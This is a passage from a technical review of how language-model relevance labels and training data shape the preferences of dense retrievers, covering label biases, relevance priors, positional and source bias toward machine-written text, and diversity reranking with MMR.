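A language model might label a passage relevant merely because it repeats the query's words. Yu and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to the start of passages that both people and models had judged irrelevant. When the added sentence was just the query, such as "do goldfish grow", Gemma 3 4B graded most of the passages perfectly relevant, though the Mistral and Qwen models mostly did not. When the sentence answered the query without using its words, most of the models gave a middle grade and rarely the top one. A middle grade could be fair for a passage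 with only one good sentence, but it makes the top grades for repeating the query harder to justify.

Saha and colleagues found a much weaker effect in ordinary documents. Among irrelevant articles, the correlation between Llama's relevance estimates and BM25 scores was 0.26 for 2009 and 0.28 for 2010. Repeated words may matter mainly when someone plants them, which would be a problem for developers whose collections include web pages written to attract searches.

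Length affects labels as well. Yu and colleagues had another model shorten and expand passages without changing their meaning. All four labelling models gave the shorter versions lower grades. Longer versions tended to get higher grades if the original grade had been low, but could get lower ones if it had been high. Changing a passage from active to passive voice made no consistent difference.

### Errors that cluster

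Training on many examples would average out most of a model's disagreements with people if they were random. Mohtadi and Demartini looked for patterns in these disagreements, using labels from Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They converted each query-passage pair into an embedding and clustered similar pairs. Within each cluster, they measured how well a model agreed with TREC's assessors using AC1, a statistic that is more reliable than kappa when nearly all the labels are the same.

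For some queries, a model agreed closely with the assessors in one cluster and hardly at all in another. The researchers flagged a query if agreement varied this much for at least two models, for example by 0.5 or more on a scale that in practice runs from about 0 to 1. They then read the ten worst queries from each year.

Many of these queries asked for a definition or description. For "physical description of spruce", the models accepted only passages close to a dictionary entry and rejected descriptive ones that the assessor had accepted. For Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, they rejected passages on the coverage of breathing-support machines that the assessor considered on topic. For "nonconformity in earth science", some of the models mistook geology passages for passages about social nonconformity.

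The query "when did rock n roll begin?" is closest to the minimum-wage case. According to Mohtadi and Demartini, the assessor accepted passages that framed the beginning in different ways, while the models either required a single fixed answer or accepted loosely related material. A model that required a single answer to the minimum-wage question might accept passages on only one side, though the study did not test politically disputed questions.

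The twenty queries are the worst of 97, so they show which kinds of error occur but not how common those errors are. Mohtadi and Demartini also treat the TREC assessor's label as correct, though the assessor may sometimes have been unusually lenient. The patterns still matter for training, because if a language model labels thousands of definition queries in the same narrow way, the errors don't average out in the retriever's training data.

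### What the instructions change

Developers can make a model's labels more or less strict by changing its prompt. Saha and colleagues, for instance, found that GPT-4.1-mini recovered 67% of the text that humans had highlighted, and 81% after they replaced the six worked examples in its prompt.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, had five models grade the same passages under each of ten personalities and with no personality assigned. They wrote the personalities as instructions, one for a high level and one for a low level of each of five traits that psychologists use to describe people: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

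The grades shifted systematically with the personality. Low agreeableness most reliably brought a model closer to the human labels. It raised GPT-4o-mini's kappa on the 2019 questions from 0.25 to 0.28 when the model reasoned step by step, and DeepSeek-V3's on another collection from 0.28 to 0.31. This may be because a less agreeable assessor rejects more passages, which would offset a tendency to overrate them. Other personalities helped only some models. High neuroticism raised Llama 3 8B's kappa on the 2020 questions from 0.06 to 0.14, which is still very low.

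These changes are modest, and none of the personalities describes what a searcher needs. Still, the changes make it likely that the characters in Qwen3 Embedding's pipeline affect its queries. A model that grades differently when playing a disagreeable person will probably also write different queries when playing a restaurant owner than when playing an economist.

### Compared with whom?

Developers who reject language models' labels may have to use crowd workers, because trained assessors are slow and expensive. Saha and colleagues cite an earlier study in which model labels correlated strongly with those of trained assessors and were generally better than crowdsourced ones. According to Yu and colleagues, Thomas and others used feedback from real searchers to choose among models and prompts, and the resulting labels were about as good as human assessors' for identifying strong search systems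 and difficult queries.

A kappa of 0.4 between a model and a trained assessor may be acceptable if the alternative is crowd workers. About a third of the time, Arabzadeh's crowd workers rejected a passage that both the label and the search system preferred.

Much of the evidence favouring machine labels is about ranking search systems, but such rankings can stay stable while the labels on individual passages change. Saha and colleagues report correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.8 or more between system rankings based on human and machine labels, but only about 0.51 in one study that considered the 20 best systems. Evaluation can also become circular when models label both the training and test data.

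Crowd workers' independent errors should largely cancel out in training. Mohtadi and Demartini cite research showing that language models often agree more with one another than with people. Replacing a crowd with one consistent model can therefore reduce noise in the labels while strengthening the bias they share. Adding a second model may not remove that bias if it makes the same mistakes.

### Whose judgment a machine label records

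The developer's judgment affects machine labels. Alibaba set the threshold at 0.7, and Google let Gemini remove people's labels. The choice of labelling model also affects the finished retriever. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-32B with Llama 3.1 8B, the number of passages labelled useful rose from 2.9 to 7.7 per query, and the retriever's score on MS MARCO fell from 0.353 to 0.330.

Whoever writes the prompt also influences the labels. With the same model and passages, asking for useful passages instead of relevant ones produced a better retriever, and the personality experiments show that wording can change grades even when the definition of relevance stays the same. A prompt can also spread one organisation's approach to many others. Yu and colleagues labelled passages with versions of UMBRELA, whose full name describes it as an open-source reproduction of Bing's relevance assessor.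 Bing also influenced MS MARCO, because its ranker chose the passages that the assessors saw. But no experiment described here tested whether changing the prompt affects which side of a contested question a retriever favours.

Developers commonly train chat models on people's ratings of answers, and those people may have rewarded answers that were confident, thorough or cautious. It would be surprising if none of this affected which passages a model labels as useful for an answer, but this is an inference. To establish it, researchers would need to train versions of one model on different people's ratings and compare the resulting labels. The studies above can't isolate this effect because they compare finished models, which also differ in size, training text and much else.

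Labels written by language models may also reflect the judgments of MS MARCO's original assessors. Yu and colleagues cannot rule out that the models they tested had seen MS MARCO's or TREC's labels during training. If they had, some of the agreement between models and people comes from memorization, and a developer who uses a model to avoid paying an assessor may get a label that repeats an assessor's decision from years ago.

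## Document preferences that retrievers learn from their labels

Passages labelled "relevant" can share features unrelated to any one query. Many may open with a clear definition, for example, or cover a well-known subject. The contrastive loss rewards any feature that separates labelled passages from the others, so a retriever can learn to rank passages with those features higher even when other passages answer the query just as well.

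### Relevance priors and findability

Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, call this tendency a relevance prior. They define it as P(R = 1 | d), the probability that document d would get a "relevant" label, given only its content and no query. This probability reflects how people build datasets, so a useful document can have a low value if dataset builders showed assessors few documents of its kind.

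Search engineers have long used priors on purpose, for instance by ranking a page higher when many other pages link to it. A learned prior is a side effect of training that developers may not know about. It can still help them. Earlier researchers used a similar signal to delete poor passages from a collection, which saved storage and computing time with little loss of accuracy.

The prior does harm if it makes relevant documents hard to find. Valentini and colleagues measure this with findability, which is how high a document ranks, on average, for the queries to which it is relevant:

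F(d) = (1/|Q_d|) · Σ s(q)

Q_d is the set of queries to which d is relevant, and |Q_d| is the number of queries in that set. The score s(q) is 1 divided by the document's rank for query q, or 0 if the document falls outside the top 100. A document that ranks 1st, 4th and 150th for its three queries has a findability of (1 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or about 0.42.

### A planted preference

Valentini and colleagues tested whether a retriever can learn a prior from its labels by adding an artificial one to the data. They took 1,000 questions with relevant answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and added about 200,000 unjudged answers of similar length and on similar topics. In one version, they put the string "[X]" at the start of 90% of the relevant answers and 10% of the unjudged ones. In a second, all the relevant answers and none of the unjudged ones had the marker. In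 a third, half of each group had it, so it carried no information about relevance.

The researchers fine-tuned two small models on each version and tested them on 1,000 other questions, in which half of the relevant answers had the marker. The models trained on the first two versions ranked relevant answers lower if they lacked "[X]", and the gap was larger when the marker had been a more reliable sign of relevance. Neither the models trained on the third version nor BM25 showed this gap.

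Because the marker was meaningless and the researchers controlled where it appeared, the experiment shows that a skew in the labels can make some documents easier to find than others. But "[X]" is much easier to detect than a difference in style or subject, and real datasets contain many weaker signals at once.

### Priors in working retrievers

Valentini and colleagues then looked for priors in three large retrievers that score well on public benchmarks: BGE, Nvidia's NV-Embed and Alibaba's GTE. They concentrated on BGE because its training data are public. They left the retriever unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its document embeddings:

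P(R = 1 | d) = σ(w · φ(d) + b)

Here φ(d) is the document's embedding, w and b are numbers the classifier learns, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The classifier learned from about 2.3 million documents labelled relevant and 13 million hard negatives, without any queries. If it can pick out relevant documents in other datasets, the embeddings must contain information about which documents tend to be labelled relevant.

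The researchers scored it by AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen relevant document above a randomly chosen unjudged one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was about 0.62 for MS MARCO, 0.55 for the Stack Exchange answers, and no better than chance for two sets of scientific and medical documents, but much higher for the four datasets in the table. For these four, the researchers had a language model describe how relevant documents differ from unjudged ones, based on 500 pairs with one document of each kind. The last column is the share of new documents that a second language model sorted correctly using only that description, where guessing would give 50%.

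| Dataset | AUC | Documents labelled relevant | Unjudged documents | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.93 | Thorough summaries of well-known subjects | Very short articles on obscure subjects | 81% |
| Climate-FEVER | 0.90 | Long overviews of climate science and other global topics | Very short articles on minor, local subjects | 90% |
| MIRACL | 0.84 | Opening paragraphs that make sense alone | Later paragraphs with unexplained pronouns | 67% |
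| Natural Questions | 0.76 | Coherent introductory paragraphs | Fragments that lack context | 64% |

These differences fit the way people made the datasets, since FEVER's claims came from much-visited articles and MIRACL's questions from the openings of articles.

Some of this information may have been in the language model before retrieval training. When Valentini and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral 7B, BGE's base model, BGE had the higher AUC on eight of ten datasets, with the largest gaps on the four in the table. Fine-tuning therefore probably strengthened the prior. But BGE's fine-tuning data also covered tasks such as classification, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the retrieval labels.

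The three retrievers have similar priors. Valentini and colleagues trained a classifier for each retriever and compared the classifiers' scores for 10,000 Stack Exchange answers and 10,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. The correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.54 for the answers and from 0.55 to 0.69 for the paragraphs. They attribute the similarity to the large overlap in the retrievers' training data. If they are right, a developer who replaces one of these retrievers with another will keep much of the prior.

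### Are low-prior documents harder to find?

On most of the 11 datasets, all three retrievers found documents with a higher prior more easily. The trend was clear for MS MARCO, Natural Questions and FEVER and weaker for several others. For BM25, the trend was sometimes positive, sometimes negative and sometimes flat.

This pattern could have another cause. For instance, a document full of names might prompt more specific queries, which would make it easier to find. Valentini and colleagues therefore matched 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs from the top tenth of the prior with paragraphs from the bottom tenth that were similar on ten features, including length, position in the article, rare words, and how often names and numbers appear. In one pair, both were opening paragraphs of about 105 content words, but the one on the National Railway Museum in York had a high prior and the one on a historic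 row of shops in New Providence, Iowa, had a low prior.

A language model wrote four queries for each paragraph, and the dense retrievers found the high-prior paragraphs substantially more easily. BM25 also showed a gap, though a much smaller one, so the queries or some unmatched feature may explain part of the difference. For example, one query for the paragraph about the Iowa shops was about how communities rebuild commercial areas after disasters, and many other paragraphs might answer it better.

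The evidence on real retrievers is a correlation that holds up under several controls, and only the "[X]" experiment establishes a cause. Valentini and colleagues didn't measure the effect on a RAG system's answers, and they didn't find that priors lower a retriever's average score. Priors put some relevant documents at a disadvantage and help others.

### Overviews and practical guides

The same method of description shows which documents within a collection have a high prior. Among Stack Exchange answers, those with a high prior explain a concept, such as probability using a pair of dice, while those with a low prior give steps for a particular task, such as the command that discards a program's output. Among MS MARCO web pages, clean educational text has a high prior, and badly formatted or commercial pages, such as a list of the ten best laptops for video editing, have a low one. Among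 Wikipedia paragraphs, broad explanations have a higher prior than isolated facts.

The favoured scientific abstracts more often reported research on health and behaviour, while the others were on technical, mathematical subjects. The second model sorted only 59% of abstracts correctly using that description, so the description is a weak guide.

Some of these preferences, such as those against advertisements and bad formatting, would suit most users. The preference for theory over instructions is harder to defend. A person who asks how to discard a program's output needs the command, and this preference makes the retriever less likely to return the document that contains it. The assessors behind these datasets labelled what they were shown, for questions that mostly suited an encyclopedia, and never decided that explanations matter more than instructions.

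The overview of the minimum-wage debate looks like a high-prior document because it broadly explains a familiar subject. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's objection to dividing employment by population looks more like a low-prior one. A retriever with this prior might therefore rank the overview first for "does raising the minimum wage cost jobs". That ranking would suit the student better than it would suit the legislator's aide. Valentini and colleagues did not test questions of this kind.

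### Short passages, early answers and matching words

Some preferences are about a document's form rather than its subject. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) isolated four of these using Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked individual facts. The researchers turned facts into questions, such as "When was Seyhun born?", and wrote two versions of a document for each question, both containing the answer.

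| Preference | Version that retrievers favoured | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Short passages | Only the sentence with the answer | The same sentence, then the rest of the article |
| Early position | The answer comes first | The answer comes last |
| Literal matches | The name as in the question: "Seyhun" | Another form of the name: "Houshang Seyhoun" |
| Repeated names | Two extra sentences that repeat the name | Two extra sentences that do not |

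For each preference, the researchers compared a retriever's scores for the two versions across 250 questions, using the statistic

t = average difference in score / standard error of that difference

A t value beyond about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. For literal matches, t was 14.4 for a version of the retriever Contriever trained on MS MARCO and 16.6 for the retriever Dragon+. A large t means the preference is consistent from one question to the next, but the difference in score may still be small.

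Labels cannot be the only source of these preferences. Fayyaz and colleagues also tested the original Contriever, which was trained on unlabelled text, and it too favoured literal matches (t = 13.3). It was the worst at detecting whether a document contained the answer, while the Dragon retrievers, which were trained on labels, were the best. The researchers suspect that the preference for short passages comes from compressing a whole document into one embedding, where unrelated text dilutes the relevant sentence.

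The preference for short passages that Fayyaz and colleagues found may be compatible with Valentini and colleagues' finding that longer documents tend to have higher priors in most datasets, because the two studies compare different things. Fayyaz and colleagues kept the answer the same and added unhelpful text. Valentini and colleagues compared complete documents, and the short ones are often fragments or articles of two or three sentences. A retriever could score a full overview higher than a fragment and still give an overview a lower score when it includes text irrelevant to the question.

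### All the preferences at once

Fayyaz and colleagues then made retrievers choose between a document with the preferred features and one with the answer. For "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", one document repeats the game's name twice and says the game received mixed reviews, but does not name the publisher. The other names the publisher in a sentence surrounded by eight unrelated ones about a town in Nigeria. Choosing at random would pick the document with the answer half of the time. Six standard dense retrievers picked it in 0.4% to 2.4% of 250 cases, and two models that need more computation picked it in about 8%.

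This is a harsh test, because few real passages put a fact about a video game in a description of a Nigerian town. It shows that the preferences can outweigh the presence of the answer, but not how often they do so in ordinary collections.

To see the effect on a RAG system, the researchers added a false answer to the first document, such as the wrong publisher. Five of the six standard retrievers ranked this document above the true one every time, and the original Contriever did so in 98.8% of cases. With the true document, GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 88.0%. With the false document, accuracy fell to 34% below what the models reached with no document. The models received only one document, however. A system that supplies ten passages might also include the true document, and the language model could then compare the two.

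### Where the answer sits in the training documents

Researchers have traced the preference for early answers to training data more directly than any other preference. In MS MARCO, the answer to a question tends to come near the start of a passage. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, tested whether retrievers trained on answers in other positions would learn a different preference.

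Researchers divided Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had GPT-4o-mini write queries that only one part could answer. They kept a query only if three rerankers all scored the intended part clearly higher than the other two. Of the 481,236 queries that passed, 70% were about the beginning of an article, although the model had written queries for every part. A developer who used such data without balancing them would train mostly on answers from the beginning of articles.

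Yu and colleagues trained eight language models of different designs on four sets of about 41,000 examples. The answer was always at the beginning of the text in one set, in the middle in another and at the end in a third. The fourth set had equal shares of each. In all eight models, the preference for where the answer appears matched the training data. The table gives nDCG@10 for two of the models, the first tested on short passages and the second on longer ones.

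| Model | Where the answer is in the test | Trained on early answers | Trained on late answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Early | 0.672 | 0.415 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Late | 0.407 | 0.702 |
| ModernBERT-large | Early | 0.778 | 0.475 |
| ModernBERT-large | Late | 0.447 | 0.743 |

The researchers measure how much position matters as 1 minus the ratio of the lowest score to the highest. For Qwen3-0.6B, this was about 0.39 (1 − 0.407/0.672) after training on early answers and 0.07 after balanced training. Across models and tests, balanced training cut the measure by 56% to 87% compared with the worst of the three deliberately skewed versions, but the researchers did not make this comparison with an ordinary retriever. On the short passages, the balanced version had the highest average score of the four versions for five models and was within 0.007 of the highest for the other three.

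Design still has some influence. Before the training, some models slightly favored the beginning of a document and others the end, and some retained traces of this afterwards. The experiment also left out hard negatives, which most developers use, and used only queries generated by a language model.

A common benchmark can hide the problem. In FEVER, most of the evidence is near the start of the documents, and the models trained on early answers averaged 0.491, against 0.357 for the balanced models. On SciFact, where evidence is more spread out, the balanced models scored 0.393, against 0.351 for the models trained on early answers. A developer who chose between them using FEVER scores would pick the retriever more likely to miss a qualification at the end of an economic study.

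### Can rewriting the query help?

Many RAG systems rewrite the user's query before searching, as OpenAI's file search tool does. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this weakens the four preferences that Fayyaz and colleagues measured. It used the same kind of document pairs with six retrievers, for a total of 24 combinations of retriever and preference.

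When a language model simply reworded the query, the average size of t fell 54%, from 8.72 to 4.02, and the number of combinations with a significant preference dropped from 21 to 13. This was the best result of the five methods tested, but the preferences may not have become weaker. Because t is the average difference divided by its standard error, it also falls when the scores become noisier. If the average difference stays at 2 while the standard error doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, t drops from 8 to 4 even though the retriever still favours the same documents by the same amount.

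Goyal and colleagues found signs that noise was the main reason. They measured how strongly the scores correlated with each feature. After rewording, the correlation weakened by 10% for document length but strengthened by 7% for literal matches. It more than doubled for repeated names and rose by 373% for the position of the answer, although from only 0.11.

Rewording also failed when several preferences combined. Goyal and colleagues tested three retrievers on pairs of documents in which one was short and repetitive and lacked the answer, while the other was long and contained it. Rewording left the share of correct choices at 0% for one retriever and 0.8% for another, and raised it from 2.0% to 3.6% for the third.

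Another method, HyDE, has a language model write an imaginary passage that answers the query, then searches for passages similar to it. HyDE raised the third retriever's share to 20%, and to 26% when the language model first got extra training on the article behind each pair. Some of that last gain may come from training on the answer, which the article contains. Even the best result is well below the 50% expected from guessing. Goyal and colleagues did not test whether any of the methods improved a RAG system's answers.

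### Do retrievers prefer machine-written text?

In *Neural Retrievers Are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2024), Dai and colleagues reported that dense retrievers rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, which they called source bias. If this bias is widespread, a website could gain visibility by having a language model rewrite someone else's work, and the original author would lose readers. Researchers disagree about what causes the bias, and the cause affects whether different labels could remove it.

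The usual test starts with human-written passages and has a language model, often Llama 2, rewrite each one without changing its meaning. Both versions go into one collection. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, followed Dai and colleagues in computing nDCG twice for the same ranking, once with only the human versions counted as relevant and once with only the machine versions. They then compared the two scores:

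Relative Δ = (nDCG_human − nDCG_machine) / ((nDCG_human + nDCG_machine)/2) × 100%

A positive value means the retriever favours human text, and a negative value means it favours machine text. The paper's printed formula omits the division by two, but its reported values include it. At nDCG@1, which considers only the top result, the original Contriever scored 27.7 for human text and 22.7 for machine text on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. The difference is 5.0 and the average is 25.2, so Relative Δ is about +19.9, roughly twice what the printed formula would give.

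Xion and Nejdl confirmed the original finding for the retrievers Dai and colleagues had used. All four favoured machine-generated text on both SciFact and NQ320K, a version of Natural Questions, but all had been trained on MS MARCO. BM25 and other keyword methods show no uniform preference, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

### The case for predictability

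Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, blamed the predictability of machine-written text. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

PPL(d) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ) )

Here n is the number of words or word pieces in document d, and p(wᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to the i-th one. If the model assigns every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Language models tend to generate likely words, so their own text usually has low perplexity.

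Wang and colleagues had Llama 2 rewrite the same documents at several settings of temperature, which controls how often it chooses less likely words. At lower temperatures, the rewritten text was more predictable (it had lower perplexity), and the retriever ANCE gave it higher relevance scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 on all three datasets. Human reviewers found few differences in quality between the versions, so predictability, or something that changes along with it, probably affected the scores.

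A second analysis was meant to isolate the effect of perplexity from that of meaning. It predicts a document's perplexity from whether a person or a machine wrote it, and uses the predicted value to explain the retriever's score. In 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, lower perplexity significantly raised the score. However, this method assumes that machine authorship affects the score only through perplexity. If machine-written passages are also shorter or more specific, the estimated effect of perplexity includes the effects of those differences.

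Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In a simplified model, they show that weight changes that improve retrieval tend to point in the same direction as those that improve word prediction. They conclude that source bias is inherent in retrievers built from pre-trained language models, and that these retrievers had learned it from human-written text before machine-written text was common.

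### The case for training

Xion and Nejdl found no consistent preference in four retrievers trained without relevance labels, where an inherent preference should also appear. They then compared these models with versions fine-tuned on MS MARCO. The table gives Relative Δ at nDCG@1.

| Model | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
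| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| AugTriever, TQGen+ version | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever, All version | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

Contriever is the clearest case, because it favoured human text on both datasets before the training and machine text on both afterwards. On NQ320K, its score for human text rose from 23.5 to 25.9, but its score for machine text rose more, from 19.6 to 32.5.

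Xion and Nejdl write that training on MS MARCO "consistently shifts the rankings toward LLM-generated text", but in their own table only five of the eight results moved that way. The other three, E5 on SciFact and both versions of AugTriever on NQ320K, started with an extreme preference for LLM-generated text, which the training reduced or, in one case, slightly reversed. After training, seven of the eight results favoured LLM-generated text.

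Several of these figures are also fragile, because most of the E5 and AugTriever results came from models that retrieved much worse after the researchers fine-tuned them. The −75.9 for AugTriever on SciFact comes from scores of 3.0 for human text and 6.7 for machine text, or about 9 and 20 of the 300 test queries. The publicly released E5 gives firmer evidence, because it had more labelled training and retrieves well. It favoured machine text by 22.7 on SciFact and 29.4 on NQ320K.

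After fine-tuning on human-written passages from NQ320K, all four models favoured human text on that dataset, with Contriever reaching +96.4. Fine-tuning on Llama 2's rewritten versions of the same passages took Contriever to −49.7. Fine-tuning on SciFact gave mixed results. Learning from relevance labels therefore doesn't always produce a preference for machine text, and the style of the labelled passages matters a good deal.

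Xion and Nejdl also tested the perplexity explanation directly. For each pair of human and machine passages, they checked whether the passage that was more predictable to the retriever's own network also got the higher relevance score. It did in about half of the pairs or fewer, and in only 42.2% for the original Contriever on SciFact. But to measure perplexity, they attached a word-predicting component from an older model, BERT, to a retriever whose weights had since changed, so the measurements may be too noisy to rule the explanation out.

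### Fluent labels and machine text

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) offers an account that is compatible with both explanations. The passages that MS MARCO's assessors had marked as relevant had lower perplexity and used slightly more specific words than the rest of the collection. Machine-written passages differ from human-written ones in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to recognise the assessors' choices partly by their fluency will also favour machine text.

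Their evidence covers 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. They took the top five results for each query and subtracted the machine-written share from the human-written share, giving higher ranks more weight. The score runs from −1, if all five are machine-written, to +1, if all five are human-written. The five retrievers trained mainly for search with relevance labels favoured machine-written text on all 14 datasets, though not always significantly. Lengthening the machine-written passages, which are often shorter, did not reverse this. The three retrievers trained without labels had mixed preferences.

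Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned those three on MS MARCO. On MS MARCO's own test questions, Contriever's average moved from +0.280 to +0.012, and the SimCSE model's from +0.384 to −0.053. Huang and colleagues call the shift consistent, but their full results resemble those of Xion and Nejdl. Of 42 combinations of model and dataset, 34 moved towards machine text and 8 moved away from it. All eight had favoured machine text before fine-tuning and still did afterwards, but less strongly. In both studies, training on MS MARCO tends to bring retrievers to a mild or moderate preference for machine text, wherever they started.

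Hard negatives seem to strengthen the effect. When the negatives were passages that assessors had marked for other queries, the positive and negative passages both had the assessors' preferred style, and the average preference was −0.023. With hard negatives alone, which mostly come from unmarked passages, the average was −0.109. Retrieval was also better with hard negatives, so developers have a reason to accept the bias.

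Perplexity alone explains little of how these retrievers score passages. Its correlation with the relevance score was between −0.021 and −0.033 across 57.6 million query-document pairs. Fluency may be one of many small differences that add up. Huang and colleagues call training on relevance labels one plausible contributor and accept that they cannot exclude other causes.

Source bias, the preference for machine text over human text, is not inherent in dense retrievers, since Contriever favoured human text on several datasets until it was trained on MS MARCO. But labels don't explain all of the bias, because E5 and AugTriever sometimes strongly favoured machine text without training on labels. Preferences also vary among the general-purpose embedding models that developers often choose for RAG. Huang and colleagues tested an earlier BGE model on 14 datasets and found that it leaned towards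 machine text on seven and human text on the other seven.

MS MARCO's assessors used passages that were easy to write an answer from. Language models later learned to produce text with some of the same qualities, so a retriever trained on the assessors' labels can favour text from Llama 2, which did not exist when they marked the passages. The effect of a label can therefore change as new kinds of document enter the collection.

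Developers can reduce this preference without new labels. Huang and colleagues averaged the difference between the embeddings of machine and human versions of the same passages, and removed that component from every passage's embedding:

v′ = v − (v · n) n

Here v is the passage's embedding and n is the average difference, scaled to length 1. Across five datasets, this cut ANCE's average preference for machine text from 0.093 to 0.009, but it reduced the average preference of another retriever, TAS-B, only from 0.150 to 0.098.

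## Which viewpoints and sources get retrieved

A retriever usually scores each passage separately, so two passages that make the same point get almost the same score. If the job-loss study ranks first for "does raising the minimum wage cost jobs", a news report that repeats its findings and a blog post about that report will probably rank close behind. An assistant given these three passages has evidence from only one study.

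*Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) describes a HotpotQA question that needed two Wikipedia articles, one on the 1925 Birthday Honours (a list of British awards) and one on George V. Ordinary similarity search filled the top five results with the honours lists for 1925, 1915, 1924, 1926 and 1927, and missed the article on George V.

### Penalising repetition

The classic correction is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), from Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. It picks passages one at a time, and a passage loses points if it resembles one already picked:

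MMR(d) = λ · Sim₁(d, q) − (1 − λ) · max Sim₂(d, s)

Sim₁ is the relevance of passage d to query q. Sim₂ is the similarity of d to a passage s already on the list, and "max" means only the closest match counts. The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. When λ is 1, MMR gives the ordinary ranking.

Suppose A is the job-loss study, B is a news report about it, and C is the study that found few losses. A ranks first. B has a relevance of 0.88 and a similarity of 0.95 to A, while C has a relevance of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.40 to A.

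| Weight on relevance | Score of B | Score of C | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.331 | 0.7 × 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.440 | C |
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.88 − 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.697 | 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.680 | B |

The order flips at a weight of about 0.87. An assistant that reads two passages gets both studies when the weight is below that point, and one study plus its press coverage when it is above. Setting the weight therefore means judging how much relevance to give up for more varied passages. Many developers never make that judgment consciously. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for building RAG systems, leave MMR off by default and, according to Brouillette and colleagues, give no guidance on when to switch it on.

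The example also depends on the two studies having quite different embeddings. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (2026) warns that texts with opposite views often share a vocabulary and have similar embeddings, in which case MMR penalises retrieving both. The two minimum-wage studies share a subject and data sources, and if their similarity were 0.80 instead of 0.40, C's score at a weight of 0.7 would drop to 0.320 and the news report would take second place.

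### What the correction costs

Brouillette and colleagues tested MMR on 5,924 HotpotQA questions, with a language model answering from five passages. With the ordinary ranking, 50.8% of its answers matched the reference exactly. MMR lowered this to 50.3% at a weight of 0.9, 47.6% at 0.7 and 36.4% at 0.3, because it replaced useful passages with less relevant ones.

The result reversed when the researchers filled the candidate lists with near-copies, made by shuffling the sentences of existing passages. At the heaviest setting, the ordinary ranking's coverage of the documents a question needed fell from 79.0% to 52.7%, while MMR still reached 74.9%. The test was deliberately harsh, because half of the copies came from the needed documents. Overlapping passages cause a milder form of this duplication in ordinary systems. When neighbouring passages shared 75% of their text, compared with OpenAI's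 default of 50%, coverage under the ordinary ranking fell only from 78.1% to 75.0%.

The researchers therefore recommend using MMR only when the top results contain fewer distinct documents than the query needs. HotpotQA's builders fixed that number at two, but for the minimum-wage question, the developer has to choose it. A developer who thinks one good answer is enough would set it to one, and the system would never use MMR to diversify the results.

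### Do retrievers find both sides?

Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, collected 3,208 contested questions, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good, from a debate website, US opinion surveys and a set of opposing arguments. They define a perspective loosely, as an attitude or viewpoint towards the question, but most of the questions have exactly two perspectives, one for and one against. GPT-4 wrote most of the perspectives.

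A retriever succeeds on a question only if its top five passages together express every listed perspective. A language model judges whether a passage expresses a perspective. When human assessors made the same judgment, their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56.

The table shows how often two retrievers succeeded. For the last column, Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 passages from every retriever they tested except NV-Embed and checked whether all the perspectives appeared in the pool.

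| Collection | BM25, top five | NV-Embed, top five | Pooled results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 8.2% | 17.9% | 62.7% |
| Pages from a Google search | 21.6% | 35.4% | 81.0% |
| 906 million web passages | 24.7% | 39.5% | 89.2% |

For most questions, even the best combination missed at least one side. The pooled results suggest that the missing side was usually in the web collection but ranked too low, although a pool of hundreds of passages also gives the judging model more chances to wrongly decide that a passage contains a perspective. The test is lenient in that a single overview stating both positions can satisfy it.

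MMR improved coverage in only four of the eight combinations of retriever and collection that Chen and Choi tried, and in all eight it lowered the share of passages that expressed any listed perspective. Searching separately for each of several perspectives that GPT-4 drafted on the question worked in six of the eight. *WARP* (2026), a RAG system for summarising a community's opinions, similarly runs separate searches for positive, negative and neutral material. Such searches can find only the views that a person or model specified beforehand.

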